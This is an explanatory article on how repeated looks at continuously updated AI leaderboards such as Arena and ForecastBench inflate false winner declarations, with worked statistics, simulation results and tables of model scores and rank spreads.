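# Optional stopping and premature winner declarations in continuously updated AI evaluations

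## Running leaderboards and what it takes to call a winner

Optional stopping is the practice of deciding when to stop collecting data, or when to announce a result, by looking at the data so far. It has long produced false findings in experiments, and it is now a problem in artificial intelligence because many public rankings of AI models have no end date. As votes or results arrive, the organisers recompute the scores, and developers, journalists and customers who follow the standings can announce a winner on any day. The guarantee behind the usual error bars covers one look at a sample whose size was fixed in advance, but a running leaderboard allows hundreds of looks at a growing sample.

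### Kinds of running evaluation

In a live arena, people vote between two anonymous answers. The best-known one is Arena, earlier called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, traces to a 2023 research project at UC Berkeley. A visitor types a question and votes for the better of two models' answers. The site reveals the models' names right after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before then count towards the ranking. There is no answer key, so the score measures which answers visitors prefer on the questions they happen to bring. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform, presents this stream of fresh questions as the platform's main attraction. By November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) ranked 427 models based on 9,241,799 votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026)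 records new models on at least one of the site's leaderboards on more than half the days of October.

In a forecasting benchmark, models assign probabilities to events that have not happened yet. The organisers score the forecasts once the questions resolve, meaning that the answers are known. The leading example is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its founding paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), restricts the test to questions that are still unresolved when a model submits its forecasts, so the answers cannot be in the model's training data. Some questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket, and the system generates others from databases of, for instance, share prices or economic statistics. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, ForecastBench adds new questions and resolutions every night. Models are compared with a group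 of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) lists two other major benchmarks of this type, Prophet Arena and a series run by the forecasting site Metaculus. An arena can get more data by recruiting more voters, but a forecasting benchmark has to wait for its questions to resolve, so its standings keep changing long after a model has submitted its last forecast.

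More traditional benchmarks can also run indefinitely. Every model answers the same questions, a program marks each answer, and the leaderboard stays open to new models and reruns. Scores vary between reruns because language models choose words partly at random. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) observes that leaderboards still commonly rank models by a single average score, without indicating which gaps the data support.

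### Telling a gap from noise

Suppose that models A and B are equally good, so that each visitor has a one-half probability of preferring A. Statisticians call this assumption of no difference the null hypothesis. If 1,000 visitors vote, A will rarely get exactly 500 votes. The standard deviation of its count is √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about 15.8 votes, so about 95% of the time A's count will be within 1.96 standard deviations of 500, which is between 469 and 531 votes.

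An analyst could plan to wait for the thousandth vote, look once, and announce a difference only if A's count falls outside that range. The probability of announcing a difference when the two models are equal is called the false positive rate, and here it is about 5%. A method's nominal rate is the false positive rate it is designed to have, which by convention is usually 5%.

The p-value expresses the same comparison on a continuous scale. It is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A result of 520 votes to 480 has a p-value of about 0.21, so equal models would produce a gap that size or larger in about one trial in five. For 540 to 460, the p-value is about 0.01, well under the usual threshold of 0.05.

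A lead in a tournament can be too small to show which team is better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. Two equally good teams would nearly always finish at least that far apart. Wilson writes that the sample cannot confirm that the professionals were ahead, although the post's headline is that they beat the bots.

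A large p-value does not prove equality, since a small or noisy sample can produce one even when the true gap is wide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports p-values of 0.41 for the leading system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for three others. These values are consistent with parity, but also with a modest human lead that went undetected because too few questions had resolved.

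A 95% confidence interval gives the range of values that the test would not reject at the 5% level. If A wins 540 of 1,000 votes, its share is 54%, plus or minus 3.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from 50.9% to 57.1%. It excludes 50%, which matches the p-value below 0.05. The 95% means that among many studies that each fix their sample size in advance and compute the interval once, about 95% of the intervals will contain the true value. This kind of interval is called a fixed-sample interval.

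Confidence intervals came late to AI benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, criticized a "highest number is best" mentality and credited Chatbot Arena with popularizing confidence intervals, though most question-and-answer tests still had none. Miller's basic interval is the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Comparing two models question by question removes the noise from some questions being hard for both. The standard error also needs correcting when questions share a source, such as a passage of text, because they carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On one reading test, this correction tripled the standard error.

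All of this assumes a single analysis. Later work considers leaderboards that stay open. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a test designed for a fixed number of questions no longer controls its false positive rate if someone can look at the data and then decide whether to stop.

### From votes to rating points

An arena has to rank hundreds of models, most of which have seldom or never met each other. It does so with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons that gives each competitor a single number for its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

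P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The difference a − b is the logarithm of the odds that A wins, known as the log-odds. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

Arena reports the strengths on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303, so one unit of log-odds equals 400/2.303, or 173.7 points. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of votes, and a 7-point lead to winning 51%.

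The same conversion gives a rough idea of how precise a score can be. Take a model that collects n votes against evenly matched opponents whose strengths are known exactly, and leave out ties. Its share of wins is close to one half, with a standard error of 1/(2√n). Near one half, a small change in the share changes the log-odds by four times as much, so the standard error of the log-odds is 2/√n. Multiplying by 173.7 converts this to points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives the half-width of the 95% interval:

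1.96 × 173.7 × 2/√n ≈ 681/√n.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets a minimum of 1,000 votes for listing a model. The interval's half-width is about 22 points at that minimum and about 7 points at 10,000 votes. Halving the interval takes four times as many votes.

Real intervals come close to this. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), in its weekly *AI大模型周榜* (2026), reprinted Arena's scores with their intervals and vote counts on November 23, 2026:

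| Model | Votes | 681/√n | Published half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4,262 | 10.4 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27,193 | 4.1 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 45,315 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84,188 | 2.3 | 3 |

At the higher vote counts, the published intervals are a little wider than the formula predicts. Most of the difference probably arises because the formula leaves out the uncertainty in the opponents' scores and because lopsided pairings yield less information per vote than even ones.

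In that table Carbon led Argon by 1,527 points to 1,520. The uncertainty in the gap combines the uncertainties in both scores. If the two errors are independent, the gap's interval has a half-width of √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points in Argon's favour to 18 in Carbon's. By the rough formula, each model would need about 19,000 votes to shrink that interval to ±7. Checking whether the separate intervals overlap is a cruder and stricter test. Two scores with half-widths of 10 stop overlapping only at a gap of 20 points, while the interval for their difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds 14.

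### Declarations and how they go wrong

A declaration is a public statement that one model is better than another, or is the best. A look is one inspection of the standings at which someone could make a declaration. The person looking doesn't have to work for the leaderboard.

Evaluators declare winners themselves, and developers do so in product launches. Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs its own arenas, wrote "after a day of voting" that it could "confidently declare" Google's video model Veo 3 Preview substantially better than Veo 2. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* announced that the model "tops the LMArena Leaderboard" with a score of 1501 and gave no interval. This was true of the model's position in the table, but most readers will have taken it as a claim about the model itself, and that claim needs statistical support.

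The press also declares winners on these leaderboards. In mid-November 2026, an IT之家 headline said Gemini 4 Carbon had stormed to the top on its debut, but the article put its lead at 4 points and called the top two models tied within the margin of error. Nine days later, 杨 (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* that Google's Gemini 4 models had taken the first three places. The third-placed model, Gemini 4 Neon, had the same score as Meta's Muse Wonder in fourth, 1,512 points.

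Declaring the wrong winner can lead buyers to pay for an advantage that does not exist, developers to build on a change that did not help, and regulators to misjudge which models are the most capable. AI developers and other companies already spend heavily on evaluations. Constantin reports that by June 2026 Arena was selling them evaluations at a rate of $100 million a year.

Declarations go wrong in four separate ways, and a leaderboard can cure one of them while keeping the other three.

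Optional stopping proper concerns repeated looks at the data. If two models are equally good, a check at the thousandth vote has a 5% chance of showing a difference between them. Checks at the two-thousandth and three-thousandth votes add further chances of a false difference. For someone who checks each time and announces the first apparent difference, the total chance of a false announcement is above 5%, but the published interval accounts for only one check.

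Making many comparisons produces false differences even if everyone looks only once. Among 20 independent comparisons of equal models, each tested at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Arena's 427 text models form 90,951 pairs, and each new model adds a comparison with every model already listed. The site also ranks models by subject, and for software and IT questions, Arena (2026) named a leader that was 1 point ahead. In *The Copier Line*, the forum author Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with the market prices they had received along with the questions. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. If all of them had been exactly as accurate as the market, about 26 would, by luck alone, have passed a one-sided 5% test for beating it. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that none had beaten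 the market.

The model at the top of a leaderboard is usually there partly by luck, so its score tends to be too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, and *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the idea to language-model leaderboards. With ten equally strong models and 1,000 votes for each, the highest score will exceed the true strength by about 17 points on average. Scores are inflated in the same way when a developer tests ten versions of a model in private and publishes the best one.

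Change in what is measured is the hardest of the four to see in a table of scores. Each score estimates a specific quantity, its estimand, which can drift on a running leaderboard. On May 12, 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into battles between two models partway through. These votes involve longer, harder prompts and more programming, and Arena warned that scores could shift slightly as it added older votes of this kind. It also corrected for two biases it had found in them. In forecasting, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with human superforecasts from a single round in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare results across years. It concedes that the extrapolation grows less reliable over time, and resolving more questions will not fix that.

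## How repeated looks turn noise into a winner

### A gap that wanders

Take two equally good models again. Each vote moves A's lead up or down by one, and after n votes the lead has a standard deviation of √n. Dividing by √n puts leads at different sample sizes on the same scale:

z = (votes for A − votes for B) / √n.

This standardised gap has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at every sample size. The 95% fixed-sample interval excludes a tie whenever z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. This happens about 5% of the time at any single sample size chosen in advance.

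As votes arrive, z changes slowly because the sample at each look contains all the votes from earlier looks. The correlation between z after m votes and z after n votes is √(m/n), or 0.71 for the thousandth and two-thousandth votes. With looks at those two points, the chance of at least one false difference would stay at 5% if the two values were perfectly correlated, and would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, if they were independent. The actual chance is 8.3%. A third look after another thousand votes raises it to 10.7%, and a fourth to 12.6%. Further looks keep raising it, by less each time.

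A false difference at one look would do little harm if the analyst kept collecting votes. Suppose A has won 535 of the first 1,000 votes by luck, which gives a z of 2.21. The next 1,000 votes will split evenly on average, so the expected lead is still 70 votes, but over 2,000 votes that gives a z of only 1.57. In about seven cases out of ten, the difference will no longer be significant at the 2,000th vote. An analyst who stops at the 1,000th vote and announces that A is better doesn't collect the votes that would probably have made the difference non-significant.

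Under optional stopping, an analyst who sees no difference collects more votes and tests again, but one who sees a difference stops, so later votes can't overturn the result. *Anytime-valid inference for continuous monitoring* (Nguyen, 2026) describes this as the normal routine in tests of software products, where a team watches a dashboard and three days in someone asks, "can we call it yet?"

### How large the effect is

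Statisticians argued about optional stopping for years with few numbers to go on. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe supplied them in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), which calculated the chance of a false difference for an analyst who tests again and again at the same threshold. Proschan, Lan and Wittes (2006), in *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials*, recomputed the figures, using the 1969 method for up to 20 looks and a million simulated trials for larger numbers:

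| Looks | 5% threshold, equal spacing | 5% threshold, worst spacing | 1% threshold, equal spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 37.3% | 99.4% | 10.7% |
| 1,000 | 53.1% | nearly 100% | 17.2% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Looks are equally spaced when the same number of votes arrives between them. If a new model gains votes at a steady rate and its developer checks every day for 100 days, the chance of finding a false difference between it and an equally good rival is about 37%. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated a two-group study with 100 looks and got 37.6%.

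A stricter threshold helps, but only for a limited number of looks. At a 1% threshold, the chance of finding a false difference is still below 5% after ten looks but exceeds 10% after 100.

These figures assume that z follows a normal distribution, which is accurate when hundreds of votes arrive between looks. Someone who tests after every single vote, starting with the first, faces a lower risk. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives 22.7% for 100 tests on yes-or-no results, against 37.4% for normally distributed ones. Simulations in Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014) also gave about 23%, and 26% for 150 tests. The risk is lower because very small counts cannot produce a significant result. Five votes out of five for the same model would happen by luck 6.25% of the time, so no difference can reach the 5% threshold before the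 sixth vote. This does little to reduce the risk for leaderboards, which usually publish scores only after a model has hundreds or thousands of votes.

### Why unlimited looking always finds a difference

The last row of the table follows from a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm. For two equal models, it describes how far z strays from zero in the long run:

lim sup |z| / √(2 ln ln n) = 1, with probability 1.

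The curve √(2 ln ln n) rises without limit, though extremely slowly. By the law of the iterated logarithm, z keeps returning close to this curve, however many votes have come in. Therefore z must cross any fixed threshold infinitely often, whether it is 1.96, 3 or 10.

A less technical argument leads to the same conclusion for the usual threshold. If an analyst looks after 100 votes, then 10,000, then a million, multiplying the sample by 100 each time, 99% of the votes at each later look are new, and the result has a correlation of only 0.1 with the previous one. Each look therefore has a nearly independent 5% chance of showing a false difference, so an analyst who keeps looking indefinitely is certain to find one.

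It can take a very long time, however. Darling and Erdős, in *A Limit Theorem for the Maximum of Normalized Sums*, worked out the distribution of the highest z reached so far, and its typical size grows at the same rate as the curve. The curve is at 2.29 after a million votes and 2.46 after a billion, and it does not reach 3 until about 10³⁹ votes. No arena will run that long, so in practice what matters is how much error builds up over the sample sizes that arenas actually collect. For a leaderboard with no end date, though, the theorem implies that no fixed threshold, however strict, can keep the false positive rate at 5% forever, so the threshold has to rise as votes accumulate.

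### Why a minimum number of votes helps only in part

The risk of a false positive depends on the spacing of the looks as well as their number. In the table, ten looks give a false positive rate of 19.3% with equal spacing but 40.1% with the worst spacing, in which each sample is vastly larger than the last. The rates differ because the correlation between two looks depends on the ratio of their sample sizes, m/n. Since only this ratio matters, five looks at 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 votes carry the same risk as five looks at ten times those numbers.

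Early looks add the most to the risk of declaring a false winner. Proschan and colleagues point out that the first half of a study with eight equally spaced looks carries the same risk as a complete study with four. That risk is 12.6%, and it rises to 17.6% after all eight looks. With 100 equally spaced looks, the first ten account for more than half of the total risk, because the sample grows tenfold between the first look and the tenth, and only tenfold again over the remaining 90.

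An approximation in Siegmund (1985), in *Boundary Crossing Probabilities and Statistical Applications*, covers the extreme case of someone who watches continuously. If b is the threshold and φ(b) is the height of the normal curve at b, the chance of a false difference between the first and the last sample size is roughly

(b − 1/b) φ(b) ln(last/first) + 4φ(b)/b.

For the usual threshold of 1.96, this comes to 0.085 × ln(last/first) + 0.119. Watching the results while the sample grows tenfold gives a false positive rate of about 31%, and a hundredfold increase gives about 51%. Siegmund compared the approximation with exact numerical results and found it quite accurate even when the probabilities are not small. It fails for very large ratios, because it exceeds 100% once the sample has grown more than about 30,000-fold.

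Applied to the 1,000 votes that Arena requires before it lists a model, the formula shows how much a minimum can achieve. Consider someone who would otherwise have watched two equal models from the hundredth vote to the ten-thousandth. The minimum cuts that person's chance of seeing a false difference from 51% to 31%, which is a real improvement but still six times the nominal rate. The benefit also wears off as votes accumulate. By 100,000 votes the sample has grown a hundredfold since the listing, and the chance is back at 51%. A minimum of 10,000 votes would restore it to 31%, until the model reached a million. (These figures are for a single pair of models that gain votes in step; gaps between real Arena scores will follow them only roughly.)

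Over a tenfold range of sample sizes, cutting thousands of looks down to ten removes less than half of the risk of finding a false difference. Ten equally spaced looks produce one 19.3% of the time, compared with about 31% for continuous watching.

### Six equal models under constant watching

A leaderboard compares many models at once, and its organisers may already correct for the number of comparisons. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, tested whether such a correction also protects against repeated looks. They simulated six models with the same accuracy, 60.2%, and gave them the same 2,000 questions, some harder than others for every model. After every tenth question, they calculated the range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold. They used a standard fixed-sample method, which tests all 30 ordered pairs of models for a difference, tightens the thresholds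 to allow for 30 tests, and converts the significant differences into ranks. They repeated the simulation 5,000 times and counted a run as wrong if it ever ranked one model above another.

They used two tests. McNemar's test considers only the questions that exactly one of the two models got right, and it is exact at any sample size. The paired z-test relies on a normal approximation. With a single planned look, the first gave a wrong result in 3.3% of runs and the second in 3.6%, both within the promised 5%. With 200 looks, the results were much worse:

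| True standing of the six models | McNemar's test | Paired z-test |
|---|---|---|
| All six tied | 30% | 51% |
| Two tied pairs, two models apart | 9.7% | 18% |
| No exact ties, but some gaps of 0.4 percentage points | 4.6% | 11.7% |

The correction for multiple comparisons applied throughout, so multiple comparisons cannot explain the failures. Khosravi and Huo's own method, which allows for constant checking of the results, erred in only 1.6% of runs when all six models were tied.

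Khosravi and Huo attribute the inflation to monitoring alone, since both tests were sound at a single look. This is clearly right for McNemar's test, but the z-test may also have been inaccurate at the early looks. The first three came after only ten, twenty and thirty questions, when the normal approximation is poor, whereas the single look presumably came after all 2,000. Some of the gap between 30% and 51% may therefore come from the poor approximation, which a minimum sample size would fix.

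The milder results in the lower rows are probably closer to what happens on real leaderboards. When all six models are tied, any of the 15 pairs can produce a false difference, in either direction. When only two pairs are tied, nearly all of the risk comes from those two pairs. If one model is slightly better than another, only a result favoring the worse model counts as an error, although the analyst may still greatly overestimate the gap.

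The same researchers found little harm on real data. They took the twenty highest-scoring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, and revealed the questions of six benchmarks in 50 random orders each. Rank ranges based on the paired z-test were wrong at some look in at most two of the 50 orders on any benchmark. Exact ties are rare among real models. A benchmark also has a fixed list of questions, so its scores settle on their final values as the questions run out, leaving little room for a false difference. An arena lacks this safeguard because it never runs out of votes. The experiment with six tied models is best read as a warning about close races on open-ended leaderboards, which often occur at the top of an arena.

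### Exaggeration at the moment of stopping

Stopping at a significant result also distorts the estimated gap between two models, even when one really is better. Suppose A's true share of votes against B is 52%, a lead of 14 points on Arena's scale. An analyst checks the result after 1,000 votes and announces a winner if the difference is significant. A needs at least 531 votes to be announced, so its announced share is always at least 53.1%, above the true 52%. A gets that many votes about 25% of the time, and its share in those cases averages about 54%. An announcement that A won would therefore typically give it a lead of about 28 points, twice the real one.

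At 10,000 votes the problem almost disappears. The significance threshold is then about 51%, below A's true share, so A passes it 98% of the time, and its average share when it does is 52.0%. Early announcements exaggerate the most, because only a large gap can be significant in a small sample. At 1,000 votes the half-width is about 22 points, so any significant lead must appear at least that large, whatever its true size.

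If the analyst continued to 2,000 votes whenever the first look showed no clear winner, and published A's share in every case, the average over all such studies would be only about a quarter of a percentage point too high. Studies that end at the first look report about 54%, but those that continue report 51.7% on average, which nearly offsets the early overestimates. However, people are more likely to hear about an exciting early lead than a modest result after twice as many votes.

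Proschan and colleagues warn of stopping on a "random high" and prove that, for a one-sided test, it leads to overestimates on average, whatever the number of looks. A lucky run of votes ends the count, so it keeps its full weight in the final share, whereas the count continues after an unlucky run and later votes dilute it. The winner's curse is similar, but it comes from selecting the luckiest of several models rather than the luckiest moment for one.

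The bias can be small if the rules make early stopping difficult. In a worked example in the same book, a trial comparing two diets stops at the third of five planned looks, under rules that required very strong evidence to stop at either of the first two. The observed difference in blood pressure is 2.75 millimetres of mercury, and correcting for the early stop lowers the estimate to 2.59.

Repeated looks also make ordinary p-values misleading. Siegmund re-examined the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which gave 3,837 patients either the drug propranolol or a placebo. Its monitoring committee planned seven reviews and ended the trial after the sixth, when z was 2.82. In an ordinary test, that z gives a p-value of about 0.005. The published value was 0.01, which Siegmund thought was still too small. Under a comparable stopping rule, the p-value was about 0.023, so the drug's benefit remained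 significant but the evidence was weaker than it seemed. At the second review, z was 2.24, so the committee would have stopped the trial two years earlier if it had used an unadjusted threshold of 1.96.

### Why an announcement counts as stopping

One objection is that voting in an arena continues after a developer announces a victory, so later votes will shrink the lead if it was a fluke. On this view, warnings from clinical trials do not apply, because a trial that ends early can never collect the missing data.

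The false positive rate does not depend on whether the organisers close the arena or keep collecting votes after someone announces a winner. A false declaration occurs if z is beyond 1.96 at any look and somebody announces a winner at that point. Khosravi and Huo count errors in this way, treating a run as wrong if any report was wrong at any look. Their guarantee covers every moment that someone might pick, "stopping or otherwise". This includes a developer searching a month of standings and quoting the most flattering day, because the choice of day depends on the data even though no one stopped the evaluation then.

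Continued voting can correct the leaderboard. In the earlier example, where A had won 535 of the first 1,000 votes by luck, the lead would probably have disappeared by the 2,000th vote. But later votes don't change an announcement. Google's launch post for Gemini 3 gives the model's score as 1501. A customer who read that post and signed a contract acted on the standings that day, so for them data collection effectively ended with the announcement.

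The objection holds for someone who compares two particular models on a date fixed for unrelated reasons, such as a budget deadline. That reader takes a single look at a sample that the results did not influence, so the ordinary interval keeps its 5% error rate no matter how many others have been watching. But people who declare winners rarely choose their dates this way. A developer has a strong incentive to publish on the day its model takes the lead, but not when it falls back to a tie. With several developers and many journalists watching the same table, someone is likely to notice almost every apparent lead.

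The 5% error rate of an ordinary confidence interval describes how often a procedure goes wrong, and that procedure includes choosing when to declare a winner. This is true even if, as Bayesian statisticians generally hold, the reason for stopping has no bearing on what the data show. If a declared winner's lead later disappears, the organisation could limit the damage by withdrawing the declaration as prominently as it made it. Each false claim would then stand for less time, but the organisation would still make just as many.

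## When live arenas list, rank and announce a model

Arena decides when a new model's score first appears in its table. Votes keep arriving afterwards, and developers and journalists decide when to announce a winner. Arena's listing rules therefore act as a stopping rule for the first published score, but not for later announcements.

### From the first vote to a published score

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the procedure for a model that the public can already use. Arena adds the model to its battles, tells the community, and collects votes until the rating "stabilizes", which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. It then lists the score. Once a test has begun, Arena will not pause or end it, and it publishes the score whatever the result. A developer therefore can't halt the count at a lucky high or bury a disappointing score. (Unreleased models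 are different, because their developers may withdraw them.)

Arena doesn't define "stable". It gives no target width for the interval, no limit on how far the score may still move, and no period over which to measure the movement. If "stable" means that the interval is narrow enough, the listing date depends almost entirely on the number of votes and hardly at all on who is ahead, so waiting for stability does little harm. If it means that the score has stopped moving, a score can look stable long before it is accurate. At 1,000 votes, when the interval is still ±22 points, another 100 votes would typically move the score by only about 3 points, because they make up just one-eleventh of the new total. The score could look almost flat on a chart while being 20 points off. Someone judging stability by eye might also wait longer when a score looks surprising, which would make the listing date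 depend on the result.

New models often enter with only a few thousand votes. In the tables that IT之家 reprinted for the week ending September 6, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entered the web-development board, where people compare working web pages, with 1,199 votes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 entered the text board with 2,906. Subject rankings can use even fewer votes because each includes only part of a model's total. In July, IT之家 reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had entered the top ten for coding. It had 798 coding votes and was one point behind ninth place, with an interval of ±22 points.

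### Preliminary scores

Developers test many models on Arena under anonymous labels before release. If a developer later releases the model, Arena can list it using the votes from that testing. Since September 18, 2025, Arena has marked such scores as preliminary until it collects enough votes after the release, though it has not published how many are enough. Arena explained that scores may shift as the community's questions and votes change after a launch, so the preliminary tag reflects a possible change in the mix of votes as well as a small sample.

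The tag can last for months. Arena added GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to the web-development board on April 9, 2026. In early August, the model had 7,377 votes, but IT之家 still showed it on that board with a "pre-release" mark, apparently a translation of Arena's tag.

A developer can also get a preliminary score before a general release, but only if it offers the model on Arena, publicly promises to release it elsewhere within two weeks, and confirms in writing that the two versions are identical. Gemini 4 Carbon seems to have taken this route. On October 28, Artificial Analysis (2026) named Carbon the new number one on its own index of test results and noted that only selected users had access. 杨 dates Carbon's first place on Arena to the next day, although IT之家 did not report its debut until mid-November. Google made the model generally available on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu,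 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

Carbon's vote count then stopped growing while the model was in first place. It had 4,273 votes in IT之家's table for the week ending November 15 and 4,255 in the table two weeks later. The slight fall presumably reflects votes that Arena's filters removed. Over the same two weeks, Gemini 4 Argon's total rose from 20,779 to 28,856. IT之家 gives no reason for the halt, and Arena's stated policy is that public models typically have the same chance of appearing in a battle. If Carbon's score is still preliminary, it is not getting the new votes it needs to lose that tag.

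### The intervals allow for one look

Arena's intervals are not adjusted for repeated looks at the data. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduced the open-source code behind the leaderboards, included sample output with an estimated variance of 10.85 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving a standard error of 3.29 points. The interval's half-width was 6.46 points, or 1.96 standard errors, which makes it a fixed-sample interval.

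Arena's intervals from November 2026 are still close to the rough formula 681/√n, so it does not seem to have added a correction since. For Gemini 4 Neon, with 5,555 votes, the published half-width was 9 points and the formula gives 9.1. A correction for constant monitoring would make the intervals visibly wider. By Siegmund's approximation, keeping the false positive rate for one pair of models at 5% while their samples grow tenfold would require an interval of about 2.84 standard errors on each side, which is 45% wider.

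### How the rank spread works

In November 2025, Arena began to publish two ranks for each model. The raw rank is simply the model's position by score, with no ties. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst position that the confidence intervals allow:

best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower endpoint is above this model's upper endpoint

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper endpoint is above this model's lower endpoint.

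Arena counts only other models when it works out the worst ranks in its tables, though its wording leaves out "other" in the second line. Taken literally, that wording would count the model itself and make every worst rank one place too low. In a version of the text table that leaves out tied votes, the leading model scores 1550 ±13, which puts its lower endpoint at 1537. Two other models have upper endpoints above 1537, and Arena gives the leader a spread of 1 to 3.

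The following spreads come from the rounded scores that IT之家 published for November 16–22, 2026, counting only the ten models at the top of the table:

| Model | Score | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ±10 | 1517–1537 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ±5 | 1515–1525 | 1–4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ±9 | 1504–1522 | 1–10 |
| Muse Wonder | 1511 ±6 | 1505–1517 | 1–9 |
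| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 ±6 | 1500–1512 | 3–10 |

No model's lower endpoint is above 1537, so Carbon's best rank is 1. Argon and Neon have upper endpoints above 1517, so Carbon's worst rank is 3. Muse Wonder's upper endpoint is exactly 1517, so it isn't counted. A week later, Muse Wonder's score had risen by one point, which widened Carbon's spread to 1–4.

A direct comparison between Carbon and Argon is just as inconclusive. If the errors are independent, their 7-point gap has a z of about 1.2 and a p-value of 0.22. More votes for Argon won't resolve this, because Carbon's uncertainty of ±10 points would exceed the gap even if Argon's score were known exactly. That uncertainty can't shrink until Carbon receives new votes.

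Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this rule can produce ties between models that are clearly different. The spreads of Carbon and Opus 5.5 both include third place, so the two models count as tied. Yet their intervals are 5 points apart, and the 21-point gap between their scores has a z of about 3.5. The spread of every model in the top ten includes third place, so the rule also ties Carbon with Claude Opus 4.7, which is in tenth place and 26 points behind. The intervals are a better guide than the spreads for comparing two models.

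Checking whether two intervals overlap gives some accidental protection against repeated looks. Intervals of equal width separate only when z exceeds 2.77, rather than the usual 1.96. By Siegmund's approximation, someone who continuously watches two equal models while their votes grow tenfold has about a 6% chance of seeing a false difference, compared with 31% at the usual threshold. Over a hundredfold increase, the chance is about 11% instead of 51%. The protection is weaker when the intervals differ in width. With half-widths of 10 and 5, like Carbon's and Argon's, the chance over a tenfold increase is about 8%. These figures apply to one pair, and errors are more likely on a leaderboard with several close rivals at the top. Still, waiting for the intervals to separate is much safer than following the raw ranks.

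### What happens to first scores

If people notice models when luck has raised their scores, those scores should tend to fall afterwards. IT之家's weekly tables let readers follow ten models from the summer of 2026. On the first date shown, each had been listed for at most eleven days, except perhaps Kimi K3, whose listing date is not in Arena's changelog.

| Board and model | Early score | Later score | Change |
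|---|---|---|---|
| Text: Muse Spark 1.1 | 1493 ±8 (July 19) | 1492 ±5 (Sept. 6) | −1 |
| Text: Kimi K3 | 1486 ±11 (July 19) | 1489 ±5 (Sept. 6) | +3 |
| Text: Claude Opus 5 (High) | 1492 ±6 (Aug. 2) | 1493 ±5 (Sept. 6) | +1 |
| Text: Qwen 3.8 Max | 1496 ±10 (Aug. 2) | 1480 ±6 (Sept. 6) | −16 |
| Text: Claude Fable 5.1 | 1504 ±11 (Sept. 6) | 1502 ±5 (Nov. 15) | −2 |
| Text: Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1494 ±9 (Sept. 6) | 1497 ±4 (Nov. 15) | +3 |
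| Web: Claude Opus 5 (Max) | 1705 ±15 (Aug. 2) | 1688 ±8 (Sept. 6) | −17 |
| Web: Claude Opus 5 (High) | 1669 ±11 (Aug. 2) | 1661 ±7 (Sept. 6) | −8 |
| Web: Qwen 3.8 Max | 1668 ±18 (Aug. 2) | 1670 ±12 (Sept. 6) | +2 |
| Web: GPT-6 Astra | 1797 ±24 (Sept. 6) | 1764 ±9 (Nov. 15) | −33 |
| Web: Claude Fable 5.1 | 1762 ±16 (Sept. 6) | 1742 ±8 (Nov. 15) | −20 |
| Web: Qwen 3.8 Max 0902 | 1686 ±16 (Sept. 6) | 1676 ±6 (Nov. 15) | −10 |
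| Web: Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 1626 ±14 (Sept. 6) | 1624 ±7 (Nov. 15) | −2 |
| Web: Hy4 preview | 1621 ±16 (Sept. 6) | 1632 ±10 (Nov. 15) | +11 |

On the text board, three scores rose and three fell, and only Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max moved by more than 3 points. On the web-development board, six of the eight scores fell, and the average change across all eight was a drop of about 10 points. Larger changes were expected there because the early web scores were based on fewer votes, but chance alone should have produced about as many rises as falls.

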